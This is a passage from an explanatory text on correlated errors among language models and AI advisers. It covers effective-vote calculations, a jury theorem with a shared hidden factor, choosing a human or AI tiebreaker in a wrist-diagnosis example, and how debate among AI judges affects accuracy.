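When models get a multiple-choice question wrong, they also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that, on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best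 single model was right on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### When a whole panel agrees

Someone might hope to overcome shared errors by asking many AI systems. If k advisers have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective votes to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been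 right 99.99% of the time. The formula measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate their majority will be.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of advisers would be unanimously wrong. Condorcet's theorem shows that adding independent advisers who do better than chance makes their majority more reliable. Suppose 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes/no question. If they err independently, all 14 will be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In a simulation where a hidden factor influenced all of them, they were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions at a latent correlation of 0.2 and about once in 66 at 0.5.

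Even a good panel will often be divided. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent on about 61% of questions, although the majority is almost always right. For independent and equally accurate advisers, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 vote and a 2–0 vote both give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.845.

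The average correlation between pairs of advisers doesn't determine how well a panel will perform. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with three advisers, each right 70% of the time, whose errors have a correlation of 0.52. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on 20%. Their majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% if they were independent, because there are no questions on which only one adviser is right and gets outvoted. But all three are wrong on 20% of questions, compared with about 3% for independent advisers.

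A tiebreaker that picks one of the existing answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model was marked wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%. No vote or tiebreaker that picked one of the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. The true limit could be higher, since faulty answer keys are common in such tests and some answers marked wrong may have been right.

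### Choosing a tiebreaker

A useful tiebreaker is accurate, makes different errors from the person and the AI, and hasn't seen their answers. The next table compares the first two qualities for the wrists, assuming that the tiebreaker decides every disagreement (all 260, or however many remain) and that the only shared errors are those listed.

| Tiebreaker | Accuracy alone | Shared errors | Final accuracy |
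|---|---|---|---|
| Second doctor | 80% | None | 92.8% |
| Second doctor | 80% | With the first doctor, correlation 0.5 | 86.4% |
| Second aid | 90% | None | 95.4% |
| Second aid | 90% | With the first aid, correlation 0.5 | 92.7% |
| Weaker aid | 66% | None | 89.2% |

The second aid is almost as good a tiebreaker as the second doctor, even when the aid has shared errors and the doctor doesn't. The weaker aid's errors are independent of everyone else's, but using it as the tiebreaker makes the final answers worse than the first aid's own. When a tiebreaker with independent errors sides with the doctor, the first aid is more likely wrong than right only if the tiebreaker is right at least 69% of the time. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small downloadable models, but the small models were right 66% of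 the time. A panel that combined both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models from different companies.

A human tiebreaker's skill also matters. In *Beyond AI advice*, when the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of people, those in the least accurate third gained 17 percentage points more from the tree than from AI advice. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, people at every skill level did better with AI advice. Since tiebreakers handle only disputed cases, a hospital could reserve its most experienced doctors for that role.

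Showing the tiebreaker an earlier answer can create shared errors where there were none. Suppose the second doctor sees the first doctor's answer, copies it half the time and otherwise judges independently. The two doctors' errors then have a correlation of exactly 0.5, and the second doctor's support for the first raises the probability that the aid is wrong to only 0.40, instead of 0.64. If the second doctor copies the aid half the time instead, support for the first doctor still raises the probability to 0.64, but it comes on only 50 wrists instead of 100. When the second doctor supports the aid, the probability that the aid is wrong is then 0.23, compared with 0.10 if the second doctor had not seen its answer.

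Letting AI judges discuss a case may not help either. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of models that debated before deciding was as accurate as its strongest member alone. The best panel of three small models voting separately was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.
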